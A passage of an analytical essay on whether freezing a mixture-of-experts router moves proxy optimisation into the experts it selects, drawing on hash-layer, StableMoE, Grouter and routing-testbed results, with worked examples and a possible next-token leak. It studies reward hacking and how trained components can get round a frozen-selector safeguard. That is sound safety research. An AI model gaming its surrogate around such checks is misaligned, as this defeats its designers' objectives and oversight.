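# Does freezing an internal selector move proxy optimisation into the components it selects?

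## The argument, and what a frozen selector leaves free to change

Many machine-learning systems contain a selector, a part that only chooses which other part handles an input. A large language model may have a small router that chooses among hundreds of subnetworks. A search assistant has a ranking function that picks a few documents out of millions, and a robot controller may have a high-level policy that switches between skills such as walking and grasping. The subnetworks, documents and skills are the selector's components. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) surveys systems of this kind, calling the selector a "routing function" and the components "modules".

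Designers train such a system to raise a measurable quantity, called the surrogate. The surrogate is rarely identical to the external objective, which is what they want from the whole system. Proxy optimisation is any change that raises the surrogate without raising the external objective. One proposed safeguard is to freeze the selector, so that training cannot alter it to favour the surrogate. The objection is that the components then adapt to the frozen selector, so proxy optimisation moves into them instead of stopping.

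A telephone helpline has the same structure. A dispatcher passes each caller to one of two advisers, Ana and Ben. The company wants problems solved, but it can only count calls closed within ten minutes, and it pays everybody a bonus based on that count. The dispatcher notices that Ben closes nearly every call by telling people to restart the machine and ring back, so she sends everyone to Ben. The company then fixes the assignments, sending printer problems to Ana and phone problems to Ben regardless of the count. The dispatcher can no longer game the bonus, but Ana and Ben still receive it. Ana may adapt to the fixed assignments by becoming very good at printers, which is harmless, but she can also adapt by learning Ben's trick, which is a problem.

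### A mixture-of-experts layer

The best-studied selector is the router in a mixture-of-experts model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries each token through its layers as a vector of numbers, x. In an ordinary layer every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, the experts E₁ to E_N, and computes

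y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to expert i. Routers are simple things. In the form that Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, set out, the router is a matrix with one row rᵢ per expert, and the score of expert i is the product zᵢ = rᵢ·x. Under top-k choice the layer keeps the k highest scores, sets every other weight to zero, and runs only the k chosen experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) describes the usual next step, in which a softmax turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one. With three experts, scores of 2, 1 and −1, and k = 2, the first two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and the third does no computation at all.

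Routers without further guidance tend to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives no tokens receives no gradient (*Slicing and Dicing*, 2026), so it never improves enough to attract any. The common remedy is a load-balancing loss, an added training term that penalises an uneven spread. One standard version is N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. For two experts with one expert per token, an even split makes the term equal to 1, and sending every token to one expert with probability 1 makes it 2. A balanced router can still send every token to the wrong expert. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) therefore treats load balance, specialisation and the quality of individual routing decisions as separate properties.

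### The case for freezing

The safety argument starts from how easily a selector can go wrong. If one component already scores well on the surrogate for bad reasons, the selector only has to send it more inputs, and no component needs to learn anything. The selector is also small. In the one-billion-parameter model that Ahrac and colleagues trained, each layer's router has 64 rows of 1,024 numbers, or about 65,000 weights, while the experts it routes to have roughly 100 million. A designer can freeze those 65,000 weights, keep a copy and check them later with almost no effort.

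Training objectives unrelated to the task also change selectors. Ahrac and colleagues trained two copies of their model that differed only in how they balanced the load. With a load-balancing loss, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in the three layers they examined. With a method that sends no balancing gradient to the router, it was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13. The load-balancing loss had made the rows more similar, which leaves the router with less signal to distinguish experts.

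Engineers have also frozen routers to make training less wasteful. In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) tracked individual tokens as a model with an earlier router design trained. They found that 40.9% of tokens had not settled on a final expert after a fifth of training, and 15.4% still had not after four-fifths. Only one expert handles each token in the finished model, so whatever the others learned from it is wasted. They therefore trained the router for the first 6,000 of 60,000 steps, distilled its choices into a small separate router, froze that one and dropped the load-balancing loss. In their smaller setting, the test perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 18.93, against 19.20 for the best mixture-of-experts rival of the same size.

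The selector and its components also shape each other's training. Ahrac and colleagues show that, for each token, the router row of a chosen expert and that expert's own input weights receive updates along the same direction, x, differing only in scale, so each pair accumulates the same history. This is a clear case of co-adaptation, in which parts come to depend on each other's particular behaviour, whether they train together or one trains while the other stays fixed. Co-adaptation may be harmless, and in a well-behaved router it produces the division of labour, but it can also escalate out of control. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), on time-series forecasting models, attributes routing collapse to a loop in which the dominant expert improves faster because it gets more of the gradient, and the routing weights then shift further towards it. That work freezes the backbone, the shared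 pretrained network, so it supports this diagnosis better than it supports freezing routers.

Researchers have already trained models with fixed routers. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) uses a fixed-router run as its baseline for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, on operations-research problems. The baseline averaged 68.59% over four benchmarks, compared with 69.02% for the run with a trainable router. Other results are mixed. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite two studies in which fixed routing beat learned routing, one of them on synthetic data, and a third in which learned routing could do better even though the designers had built the tasks from known skills. These results concern accuracy and efficiency. They suggest that a router can be frozen without losing much of either, but give no evidence that freezing it keeps a system closer to its external objective.

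### The objection, premise by premise

The objection has no canonical statement. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. Training still rewards the surrogate.
2. The components are still trainable.
3. The components can reach features that the surrogate over-credits.

If all three hold, training will tend to build over-credited features into the components, and the frozen selector does nothing to prevent it.

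A designer can check whether the first two premises hold by reading the training code. The argument depends most on the third, which is easy to accept too quickly. An error in the surrogate matters only if it differs between the options that training compares. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example of a harmless error. If the same constant is added to every score, the surrogate is wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly, so selecting hard on it does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies errors that do hurt. If a bad output scores above the truly best output, maximising the surrogate can end at the bad one. A bad output with a middling score is less harmful and may only stall training near it. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that the surrogate scores some change a component can make too highly relative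 to the other changes it can make.

That premise is false for some surrogates. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives the definition of Skalse and colleagues, under which a surrogate is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. Components optimising such a surrogate could waste effort but could not do damage. Few practical surrogates have been proven unhackable, so the premise is usually plausible. How much damage the components could do varies from system to system.

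The general idea closest to this objection appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum. It describes an agent whose designers keep adding penalties for bad behaviour. After each one, the agent's search finds a similar act that meets the same criterion but that the penalties don't cover. For example, if the designers forbid an agent that maximises human happiness to administer heroin, it is likely to find some other chemical. According to the article, the problem requires that the search continue under the original criterion, that the space of options be too rich for anyone to list all the similar acts, and that the designers lack a complete specification of what they value. It does not arise in noughts and crosses, where anybody can list the squares.

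The parallel is good but incomplete. A penalty on one behaviour leaves similar behaviours available, but frozen router weights cannot shift even to nearby values. Any substitute has to lie in a different part of the system. The third premise is that such a substitute exists, so the analogy illustrates the objection but does not prove it.

Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that proxy optimisation will occur in the components. Saying that it *moved* there requires a comparison with the same system trained with its selector free. Three outcomes are possible, and one system can show all of them in different amounts. Freezing may remove the proxy optimisation that worked through the selector's choices. Some proxy optimisation may be left over, because the components would have changed in the same way with the selector free. Some may be relocated, meaning that the components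 do more of it because the selector is frozen. Only relocation counts against freezing the selector, though leftover proxy optimisation is a reason to do something about the components as well.

### Frozen weights and fixed assignments

How much freezing a selector fixes its choices depends on its inputs. For example, a router with rows r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1) gives a token with vector (0.6, 0.5) scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and sends it to expert 1. Suppose the router is then frozen, but the layers below it are trained until the same token arrives as (0.5, 0.6). The router now sends it to expert 2. Its choice can change while its weights are frozen because the layers that produce its inputs are still trainable.

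Fixed assignments are stronger, because the choice for each input stays the same throughout training. Dai and colleagues fix assignments by freezing both the router and the word embeddings that are its only input, so a given token always goes to the same expert. A lookup table is a simpler way to do this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current large model whose first few mixture-of-experts layers pick experts by hashing the token's ID. Fixed assignments can still leave other parts of the routing trainable. In Dai and colleagues' design, a trainable gate scales the chosen expert's output, so training can increase or decrease that expert's contribution for a given token but cannot send the token to a different expert.

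With fixed assignments it is possible to write down what the experts will do. Let a(x) be the expert assigned to input x, with one expert per input and a weight of 1, and let ℓ be the surrogate loss, which training lowers. Suppose for the moment that only the experts train. The total loss is

L = Σₓ ℓ(E_{a(x)}(x)) = Σᵢ Σ_{x: a(x)=i} ℓ(Eᵢ(x))

The second form only regroups the inputs by expert. Each expert's weights appear in only one inner sum, so the training problem splits into N separate problems, and each expert minimises the surrogate on the inputs routed to it. These problems are less separate in real models. If two experts process the same token, each one's best output depends on the other's, and all N problems share any trainable layers below the experts.

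The result by itself is only specialisation, meaning that each component becomes better at the inputs it receives than at those it does not. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, prove that specialisation can be entirely harmless. Their data fall into clusters, each with its own rule for the correct label. Any single expert of the kind they study mislabels at least one in eight test inputs. A mixture of such experts reaches nearly 100% accuracy, and each expert specialises in at least one cluster, which depends on the random starting weights. They train the router along with the experts, so the paper does not test freezing. But the loss rewarded correct labels, which were also the goal, so there was no gap between the two for training to exploit.

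The algebra does not change if that loss is replaced by a surrogate that over-credits some features. Each expert then learns whichever over-credited features occur in its own share of the inputs. Dividing up the inputs is harmless under either loss, and the harm comes from ℓ. Showing that the experts adapted to the frozen router is therefore not enough to show that they are gaming something, because the argument must also show that ℓ over-credits some features.

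### Components that gain from being selected

In the algebra above, an expert's assignments are fixed in advance, and no term in the loss rewards it for attracting more tokens. A web page's owner, by contrast, earns money from visits and may raise the page's ranking by rewriting it. When a component's reward depends on selection, the selector's score becomes a proxy to optimise, alongside whatever the rest of the system rewards. The rewritten page is also an input to the ranking function, so freezing the function's weights does not fix the assignments.

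Freezing the selector then has the unwanted side effect of giving the components a fixed target to adapt to. Wahi distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which someone also revises the evaluator in response. If the evaluator never changes, an error that gets past it once will keep getting past it. In a production system Wahi reports, revising the prompt to use a judge model's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at identifying defects did not change. That judge scored outputs and did not route anything. A ranking function whose top places are worth money both scores and routes, which makes the third premise easier to satisfy.

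### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the three outcomes differ. Each component has a true quality q and a bonus b that the surrogate wrongly adds, so its true value is V = q and its surrogate score is P = q + b. Component 1 has q = 0.6 and b = 0. Component 2 has q = 0.4 and b = 0.4, so it is the worse component but has the higher surrogate score, 0.8 against 0.6. A selector splits the inputs between them, and the system's P and V are averages weighted by that split.

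With a frozen even split and untrained components, P is 0.7 and V is 0.5. If training can change only the selector, the selector ends up sending everything to component 2. If the selector instead stays frozen and each component can trade 0.1 of q for 0.2 of b, training makes that trade in both components because it raises each one's score by 0.1.

| What training can change | Inputs to component 2 | P | V |
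|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | half | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Selector only | all | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Components only | half | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Selector and components | all | 0.9 | 0.3 |

When everything is free to train, true value V falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With the selector frozen, V falls only to 0.4. Freezing removes the selector's 0.1 share of the harm and leaves the components' 0.1 share. The components reduce V by the same amount whether or not the selector can change, so the freeze has not moved this harm into them. Proxy optimisation does occur in the components in this case, but the freeze was still worthwhile because it halved the loss.

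Freezing the selector does change the outcome for component 1. If a free selector moves first, component 1 receives no inputs, so it gets no gradient and keeps its q of 0.6. With a frozen selector, both components make the bad trade. The damage is the same in both cases when measured over the inputs the system handles, but freezing leaves anyone who hoped to reuse component 1 elsewhere worse off.

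The two shares can also depend on each other. Suppose only component 2 can make the trade. With the selector frozen, half the inputs still go to component 1, which is unspoiled, and V ends at 0.45, whereas with the selector free, all the inputs go to component 2, which is spoiled, and V ends at 0.3. The spoiling lowers V by 0.1 when the selector is free but by only 0.05 when it is frozen, so the freeze reduces the components' share as well. This is the opposite of relocation, and one would expect it wherever the selector and components reinforce each other.

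### When the pressure really moves

Relocation also requires a proxy target that training can reach. Suppose the team stops training as soon as P reaches 0.8. A free selector can reach that target by itself by sending everything to component 2, which leaves the components unchanged. A frozen selector contributes nothing, so the components have to make their trade in full before P reaches 0.8. V is 0.4 in both cases, but the freeze raises the components' share of the harm from zero to 0.1.

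An ordinary squared-error loss has the same effect as a stopping rule. In the simplest model that Xu and colleagues analyse, each expert's output is a vector that training can move freely, and the loss is the squared distance between the weighted average of those vectors and a target. Expert i moves at the rate −ηpᵢR, where R is the remaining gap, pᵢ is the routing weight of expert i, and η is the speed at which experts learn relative to the router. The router responds to the same R, so any part of the gap it closes no longer moves the experts. Xu and colleagues prove that over any fixed length of training, and for small enough η, the experts' total movement is at most proportional to η. If the router learns quickly and some mixture of the existing experts meets the target, the router can close most of the gap before the experts move far.

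Their theorems cover fixed experts and joint training. If the router is frozen instead, the same equations give dR/dt = −η(Σᵢpᵢ²)R, so the gap still shrinks to zero, but entirely through changes to the experts. With two equally weighted experts, each moves by the full original gap. If the target contains an error because it comes from a surrogate, the experts now contain that error. Freezing the router relocates the optimisation in this way only if the router could have met the target by selection alone, and before the experts did. When a reward keeps rising with b, optimisation has no such stopping point, and the components keep trading away quality whatever the selector has already done.

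Whether relocation makes the whole system worse depends on how much V is lost for each gain in P. In the example, the selector and the components both lose 0.1 of V for each 0.1 of P gained, so the two routes to P = 0.8 end at the same V. If each component instead had to give up 0.2 of q to gain 0.3 of b, the frozen system would still reach P = 0.8, but V would drop to 0.3, below the 0.4 that a free selector would have left, so freezing would have done harm. If each component had to give up only 0.02 of q to gain 0.12 of b, V would end at 0.48, and freezing would have helped even though it pushed all the proxy optimisation into the components. The objection tends to rely on relocated harm being equal to the original harm, which nothing guarantees.

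Wahi proves that if every policy available to one system is also available to another, the largest possible excess of surrogate over true value in the first system cannot exceed the largest in the second. Any policy available with a frozen selector is also available with a free one, so freezing cannot make the worst case worse. In the example as first set up, the largest excess is 0.4 with the selector frozen and 0.6 with it free. But Wahi is explicit that this does not rank the exploits that an actual optimiser finds. The frozen system that stopped at P = 0.8 with V = 0.3 is consistent with the theorem, because the free system could have done worse than that but did not need to.

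Finally, suppose the third premise is false. The selector is frozen at the even split, and each component can only raise its q by 0.1. Training makes that change, which raises P to 0.8 and V to 0.6. The components have adapted to a flawed surrogate under a frozen selector, and the system has improved. Under a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, reproduced in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), reward hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the surrogate does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. They apply the definition only to surrogates that correlate with the true reward at the outset. The two components here do not meet that condition, so the example borrows only the threshold, which is the starting V of 0.5. Components that trade quality for bonus end below it, at 0.4, while components that can only improve end above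 it, at 0.6. Had the selector been free in this last case, it would have sent every input to component 2, giving a P of 0.9 and a V of 0.5 and cancelling the components' whole improvement.

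## Experts trained under routing tables fixed in advance

Training cannot alter a selector that has no trainable parameters. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) used such a selector in language models, a fixed lookup table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to one expert before training begins. Any gain from having experts must then come from changes in the experts and the layers around them.

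### How a hash layer works

Take a model that is reading "she rowed to the bank" and has reached the last word. Its attention layers have already mixed information about rowing into the vector for "bank". An ordinary router would score all the experts against that vector. A hash layer ignores the vector when it chooses. It looks up the token "bank" in its table, finds, say, expert 17, and sends the vector there. The output at position t is

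hₜ = E_{hash(xₜ)}(h̄ₜ)

where xₜ is the token, h̄ₜ is the vector that arrives at the layer, and E with its subscript is the chosen expert. The table depends only on xₜ, but the expert works on h̄ₜ. "Bank" therefore goes to expert 17 in a sentence about loans as well, and expert 17 can still treat the two meanings differently.

With a fixed routing table, there is no router to train. Training also needs no load-balancing loss, because the table already determines how much text each expert gets. The simplest table assigns tokens to experts at random, but a few tokens make up a large share of any text, so some experts get far more work than others. The balanced version assigns tokens in order of frequency, starting with the most common, and gives each one to the expert with the lightest load so far. The loads are still somewhat uneven, because a very common token can exceed an expert's fair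 share by itself.

### Results with 64 experts

The main test was to predict Reddit comments with a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens. Roller and colleagues started from a dense model (one without experts) with 222 million parameters and replaced the feed-forward network in the seventh of its eleven decoder layers with 64 experts. That raised the parameter count to 751 million but barely changed the computation per token, since each token still passes through only one expert. They compared this model with the Switch Transformer, which has a trainable router and a load-balancing loss. A perplexity of 25 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

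| How the layer chooses an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router reading the vector (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Learned router reading only the current token | 23.43 |
| Fixed table, balanced | 23.16 |
| Fixed table, random | 23.22 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| Fixed table on the previous token | 24.16 |
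| Fixed table on position in the sequence | 25.07 |
| Fixed table on a predicted next token | 25.02 |
| Fixed table on the true next token | 1.97 |

A table that assigned tokens to experts at random beat the trained router. Nobody designed the assignment and training could not improve it, so the experts must have specialised in whatever tokens they received. A stable assignment is evidently not enough by itself, because the position table is equally fixed but did slightly worse than no experts at all. An expert under a token table receives the same 125 or so tokens repeatedly, while an expert under a position table receives the whole vocabulary.

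Making the buckets more coherent does not help either. Grouping similar tokens under one expert gave a perplexity of 23.90, and spreading them over different experts brought it back down to 23.17. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, and that these are easier to learn when different experts handle the tokens.

The fairest comparison of a free selector with a fixed one uses the learned router that reads only the current token, because it and the fixed table choose from the same information. The fixed table's perplexity was 0.27 lower. The comparison is imperfect because the learned router also had to satisfy a load-balancing loss, but it could hardly have done without one. When Roller and colleagues removed that loss from the standard Switch model, its perplexity rose to 24.80, almost the dense model's level.

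The advantage of the fixed table depends on the setting. It disappeared with 16 experts (24.01 for the hash layer, 24.00 for Switch) and grew with 128 (22.89 for the hash layer, 23.52 for Switch). With five sparse layers of 16 experts each, Switch did better, at 23.00 against 23.21. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the better method depended on the vocabulary. Switch scored 31.76 and the hash layer 32.32 with the standard dictionary of 267,739 entries, but the hash layer was slightly better with the 8,008-token dictionary, at 11.58 against 11.67. Because the text was the same both times, Roller and colleagues conclude that a table over a smaller vocabulary is easier to learn from.

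They also fine-tuned the Reddit models on a smaller set of dialogues while freezing different parts, which gives some idea of where adaptation happens. The hash model reached 13.45 with everything trainable and 13.56 with only its experts frozen, but got no lower than 14.12 with only the experts trainable. Most of the adaptation therefore happened in the shared layers. This result suggests that an auditor who inspected only the experts could miss much of the optimisation pressure, although critics of frozen selectors usually expect it to end up there.

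### The oracle hash

The last row of the table shows what Roller and colleagues call an oracle hash. Its routing table is as fixed as the others, but the layer looks up the token the model is about to predict instead of the one it has just read. Perplexity drops from 24.90 to 1.97.

The 8,008 tokens fall into 64 buckets of about 125 each. An expert now receives a vector only when the next token belongs to that expert's bucket. The expert can therefore learn to add a signal that favours its own 125 tokens over the other 7,900, and the four layers above it can combine that signal with the context. After "I poured myself a cup of", for example, the context leaves tea, coffee and a few other candidates. A table that ignores meaning will usually put tea and coffee in different buckets, so the identity of the expert is enough to determine which one comes next.

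The size of the drop is roughly what one would expect. Predicting the next token amounts to predicting its bucket and then predicting the token within that bucket. For an ideal predictor the overall perplexity is the product of the two:

perplexity of token = perplexity of bucket × perplexity of token given bucket

The oracle hash supplies the bucket, so the model doesn't have to predict it. If 24.90 stands for the left side and 1.97 for the last term, the bucket accounts for a factor of about 12.6, out of a possible 64. This is only an estimate, because real models are not ideal predictors. It still shows how much information a selector with no trainable weights can pass to its components just by choosing which one to run.

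To get part of this benefit without seeing the actual next token, Roller and colleagues had their dense model guess it and routed on the guess. The perplexity was 25.02, slightly worse than the dense model alone. The guess comes from the same preceding text that the main model already has, so it adds no new information about the next token. The table on the current token adds none either, yet it reached 23.16. Its benefit must come from dividing the work well among the experts, which routing on predicted tokens evidently doesn't do.

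The oracle hash proves the first half of the objection, that experts adapt to a fixed selector and exploit whatever information its choices carry, including information no designer would want them to have. It doesn't show any harm. Roller and colleagues trained and judged the model on predicting the next token, so there was no separate external objective that could have fallen while the surrogate rose. If somebody wanted the model to write comments, the improvement from 24.90 to 1.97 would be spurious, because the next token doesn't exist yet when a model is writing and the oracle table would have nothing to look up. Roller and colleagues present the experiment as an upper bound.

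The oracle hash doesn't show relocation either. The leak comes from the table's access to the next token, and a trainable router with the same access would probably leak too, since training would reward it for passing the answer along. Testing whether freezing increased the experts' share would require training that router as well, and the paper has no such run.

### Fixed and learned routing at larger scale

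Roller and colleagues also tried a model with 4.5 billion parameters, where the hash layer stayed ahead of BASE, a method that learns its router and forces equal loads, through all 40,000 training steps. But hashing did worse in a later study by Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, which covered 168 models with 2 to 512 experts and up to 200 billion parameters in total. They compared an improved version of BASE, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a hash that divides the token's ID by the number of experts and takes the remainder. The improved BASE was best at every model size, the reinforcement-learning router came second and the hash came last.

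The stronger competing method and the longer training (250,000 steps) seem more likely causes than the difference in how the two papers filled their tables, because Roller and colleagues found a gap of only 0.06 between their balanced and random tables. The hash-routed models still improved on dense ones at every size Clark and colleagues tried, and the same form of scaling law fitted all three methods. A designer who fixed the table for safety would lose some accuracy but keep much of the benefit of having experts.

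Large models have since used fixed tables in some of their layers. The 1.6-trillion-parameter version of *DeepSeek-V4* uses them near the input, where its predecessor had ordinary dense layers. By default, *DeepSeek-V4* has three such layers, in which a trainable gate still sets how strongly each chosen expert counts. The layers above them have learned routers. This division is consistent with the results of *MoE Routing Testbed*, which trained an eight-layer model on text in several languages. The learned routers in the first mixture-of-experts layer hardly separated the languages under any of the load-balancing methods tested, while those in the last layer separated them well. A designer may therefore lose little by using a fixed table in the early layers, where a trained router might not choose very differently.

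The main limitation of a token table is that it ignores context. *Self-Routing* (2026) removes the router's own parameters but still chooses experts from the hidden state, so its choices can shift as the model trains. Another approach is to keep the assignments fixed but take context into account when setting them, before training starts.

### Ending the moving target

*StableMoE* froze a small copy of its router a tenth of the way through training, so that the routing its experts trained under stopped changing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grouter* that this copy is made too early. Before the freeze, the model has to learn to predict text, balance the load across its experts and train the copy all at once, and the copy imitates a router that is still changing.

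When token x reaches expert i, the gradient that updates the expert contains the routing weight gᵢ(x) as a factor, so each change in the router also changes what the experts learn. Xu, Hu and colleagues define this interference as the distance between the gradient the experts receive and the one they would receive under an ideal fixed router, summed over training. Installing the ideal router from the start makes this quantity zero by definition. Freezing a poor router also gives its experts a stable target, but this can be of little benefit, as the position table shows.

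They have more direct evidence that experts come to depend on their router. They randomly scrambled the routing at several points in training. This did little damage after 1,000 steps, because the experts had not yet become very different from one another. Later in training, scrambling caused spikes in the loss. The experts had co-adapted with a trainable router, so the dependence can form without freezing.

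Grouter instead derives its router from a model that has finished training. The method trains a separate network to reproduce the scores that the first mixture-of-experts router in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, gives to each expert. The separate network has 60 million parameters, 50 million of them in its table of token embeddings. It takes the raw text as input and shares no layers with the new model. Once frozen, it can process the whole training set in advance and store its decisions next to the text. With eight experts per token, the eight expert numbers and eight weights take 24 bytes. The assignments are more rigid than in DeepSeek-V4's hash layers because training can change neither the choice of experts nor their weights. The new model uses the same stored decisions in all its mixture-of-experts layers.

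A 550-million-parameter model reportedly reached the best competing model's validation loss with 23.3% of the training data. The comparison below is against a learned router with a load-balancing loss and a second loss for stability.

| Model trained | Tokens | Loss with Grouter | Loss with learned router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-GPT-OSS | 30 billion | 2.940 | 3.346 |
| Mini-DS-V2-Lite | 30 billion | 2.469 | 3.057 |
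| Mini-Qwen3 | 50 billion | 1.763 | 2.740 |
| Small-Qwen3 | 50 billion | 1.648 | 2.633 |

In the Mini-Qwen3 result, perplexity falls from about 15.5 to 5.8. Roller and colleagues gained about 2% over Switch from a fixed table, and *StableMoE* gained even less over its best rival. Those two methods also eliminate the moving target, so if that were the only problem, they should have gained much more.

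Two of the *Grouter* results make stability an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. In the first, Xu, Hu and colleagues distilled a router from their own 550-million-parameter model and used it to train a larger one. The assignments were exactly as stable as before, but the larger model only did about as well as the baseline, so the router's source evidently mattered a great deal. In the second, the size of the gradient stayed smooth under Grouter but fluctuated under the competing methods. They attribute this to experts receiving unfamiliar tokens when the routing shifts, but one of the competing methods was a hash layer, which never sends an expert an unfamiliar token. Their version did have a trainable network that set the experts' weights, so those weights could still change during training, but the assignment of tokens to experts could not.

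The Grouter paper also suggests that Grouter sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the updates from those tokens reinforce each other. Roller and colleagues found the opposite with their clustered table. Both may be right, because Grouter can use context to group tokens and the clustered table could only compare them in isolation, but neither paper tests this explanation.

### A possible leak in the stored decisions

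The oracle hash suggests another explanation for part of the gain. Grouter's separate network consists of Transformer encoder blocks, which usually let each position attend to the whole text, including later words. Xu, Hu and colleagues credit the encoder's "global receptive field" for its advantage over other designs, but don't state whether they hide later tokens from it. If later tokens are visible, the stored decision for a token may depend on the next token, which the new model has to predict. There are more than a trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128, so the choice could easily identify that next token.

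There are two good reasons to doubt that a leak of this kind explains much. First, the network learned to imitate a router inside a language model whose input was only the preceding text, so later words were of no direct use to the imitation and any trace of them would have got in by accident. Second, Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several designs, training Mini-DS-V2-Lite for 10 billion tokens with each. The best encoder gave a loss of 3.318, and the matching decoder, a design that normally hides later tokens, gave 3.342. A simple network without attention, which cannot use neighbouring tokens at all, gave 3.359. A strong leak should have given the encoder a much larger advantage.

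That comparison stopped early, however, and experts might need time to learn to use a faint signal. In the main experiment, the same kind of model reached a loss of 2.469 after 30 billion tokens, and the gap between Grouter and its rivals widened throughout training. The average improvement of 2.80 points on six standard benchmarks is more reassuring, because the model answers these by comparing the perplexity of each option. A leak would make wrong options easier to predict as well as right ones, so it wouldn't obviously help. The benchmark gain is probably real, though much more modest than the fall in loss.

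Routing decisions computed in advance from the complete text could leak the token being predicted to the experts. A trainable router inside the model could not do this, even if training rewarded it, because it works from vectors that contain only earlier tokens. If there is a leak, the experts would exploit it, and the validation loss would improve by more than the model's ability to write. That would be a case of relocation, and the only one among these experiments. Recomputing the decisions with only the preceding text visible and training again would test for a leak by showing how much of the gap remains.

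### A reference router defined by domain

Both hash tables and Grouter leave it unclear what a good assignment would look like. *MoE Routing Testbed* avoids this problem by using data that has a sensible assignment. The text comes in equal shares from Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. The model has 270 million parameters and a single mixture-of-experts layer of 32 experts, with four experts used per token. The reference router reserves four experts for each language by setting the scores of the other 28 to minus infinity. A German token therefore always goes to the four German experts, but training still determines how much weight each one gets.

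Digits and many names occur in all eight languages, so sending them to one language's experts is arbitrary. The experimenters therefore trained a small classifier to guess the language from a single token. It was 79% accurate, and they used its confidence to decide which tokens to assign by rule. A learned router still assigned the rest.

The results were best when the rule covered about half the tokens. At that setting, the reference router had a lower validation loss than every learned router tested, across 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope. When the rule covered all tokens, the loss was higher than with fully learned routing. Each language's experts presumably had to learn about digits separately, because training could not reassign digits to other experts. Components cannot always make up for what a fixed selector prevents, whether useful or harmful, which limits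 both the objection and the safeguard.

The testbed also measures how load balancing affects the division of labour. Each training sequence is in a single language. A balancing loss computed over one German sequence is lowest when its tokens spread over all 32 experts, which the reference router does not allow. When the same loss is computed over all 64 sequences in a batch, each language can have its own experts because the loads even out across languages. In the experiments, balancing over more sequences did give better specialisation for the same evenness of load, and the choice of balancing method made little difference. The results changed when there was a hard cap on how many tokens an expert could take and the excess went unprocessed. Under a strict cap, the most aggressively balanced models were best because the others lost too many tokens.

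A repeat of the balancing-scope test used models 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The experts' loads were equally even whether the balancing loss covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences, but the validation loss was clearly lower with 64. The repeat did not include the reference router, because ordinary text has no clearly separated domains from which to build one.

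### What a distilled router passes on

Load balance is also a proxy, and rewarding it too heavily degrades the routing. A router copied from a finished model might therefore carry the effects of that proxy into experts that never trained with it. This could happen in Grouter, where Xu, Hu and colleagues match the source router's full scores, so the copy will reproduce any distortion that a balancing loss has caused in the source's choices.

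The new experts would inherit only the source router's division of the text. If that router had learned to scatter near-identical tokens over several experts to keep its loads even, the copy would scatter them too, and several new experts would each learn part of the same thing. This would waste capacity, but the new experts' own loss does not reward even loads, so training would not push them further towards balance. If the prediction loss itself over-credits a feature, the new experts would pick it up through their own training, and the inherited division could only affect which expert learned it.

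When Xu, Hu and colleagues applied the distilled router to a different collection of text, it sent far too much of that text to some experts. They attribute this to the difference between the text and the source model's training data. To correct the imbalance, they tuned the router's last layer on 50 million tokens with a load-balancing loss as the only objective, then froze the router. Its last training before freezing was therefore on a surrogate alone. Freezing a selector does not insulate it from surrogates in such a case, because it preserves the results of earlier proxy optimisation along with everything else the selector has learned.

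The damage appears to have been small here. The tuned router had much more even loads than the untuned one, but the models trained under the two differed only marginally in validation loss. A fuller test would take two source models that differ only in whether they balanced their loads over one sequence or over a whole batch, distil a router from each, and train identical new experts under each router. The testbed results give some reason to expect a difference, since source models with equally even loads can still differ in how well they divide the text.

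## Frozen weights that read learned features: routers and attention

A routing table's assignment for a token stays fixed throughout training, but a frozen router's may change, because the router reads the token's hidden state (the vector computed by the layers below), and those layers are usually still training. In the earlier two-expert example, a small change in a token's hidden state made the unchanged router send the token to a different expert.

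Such a shift can happen through drift or steering. In drift, the lower layers change for reasons unrelated to routing and happen to move the token across the boundary. In steering, the change of expert itself lowers the loss, so gradient descent produces it systematically. Steering is the greater threat to the safeguard because training could still optimise which experts are selected, even though it can't alter the router.

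### How a loss steers a frozen router

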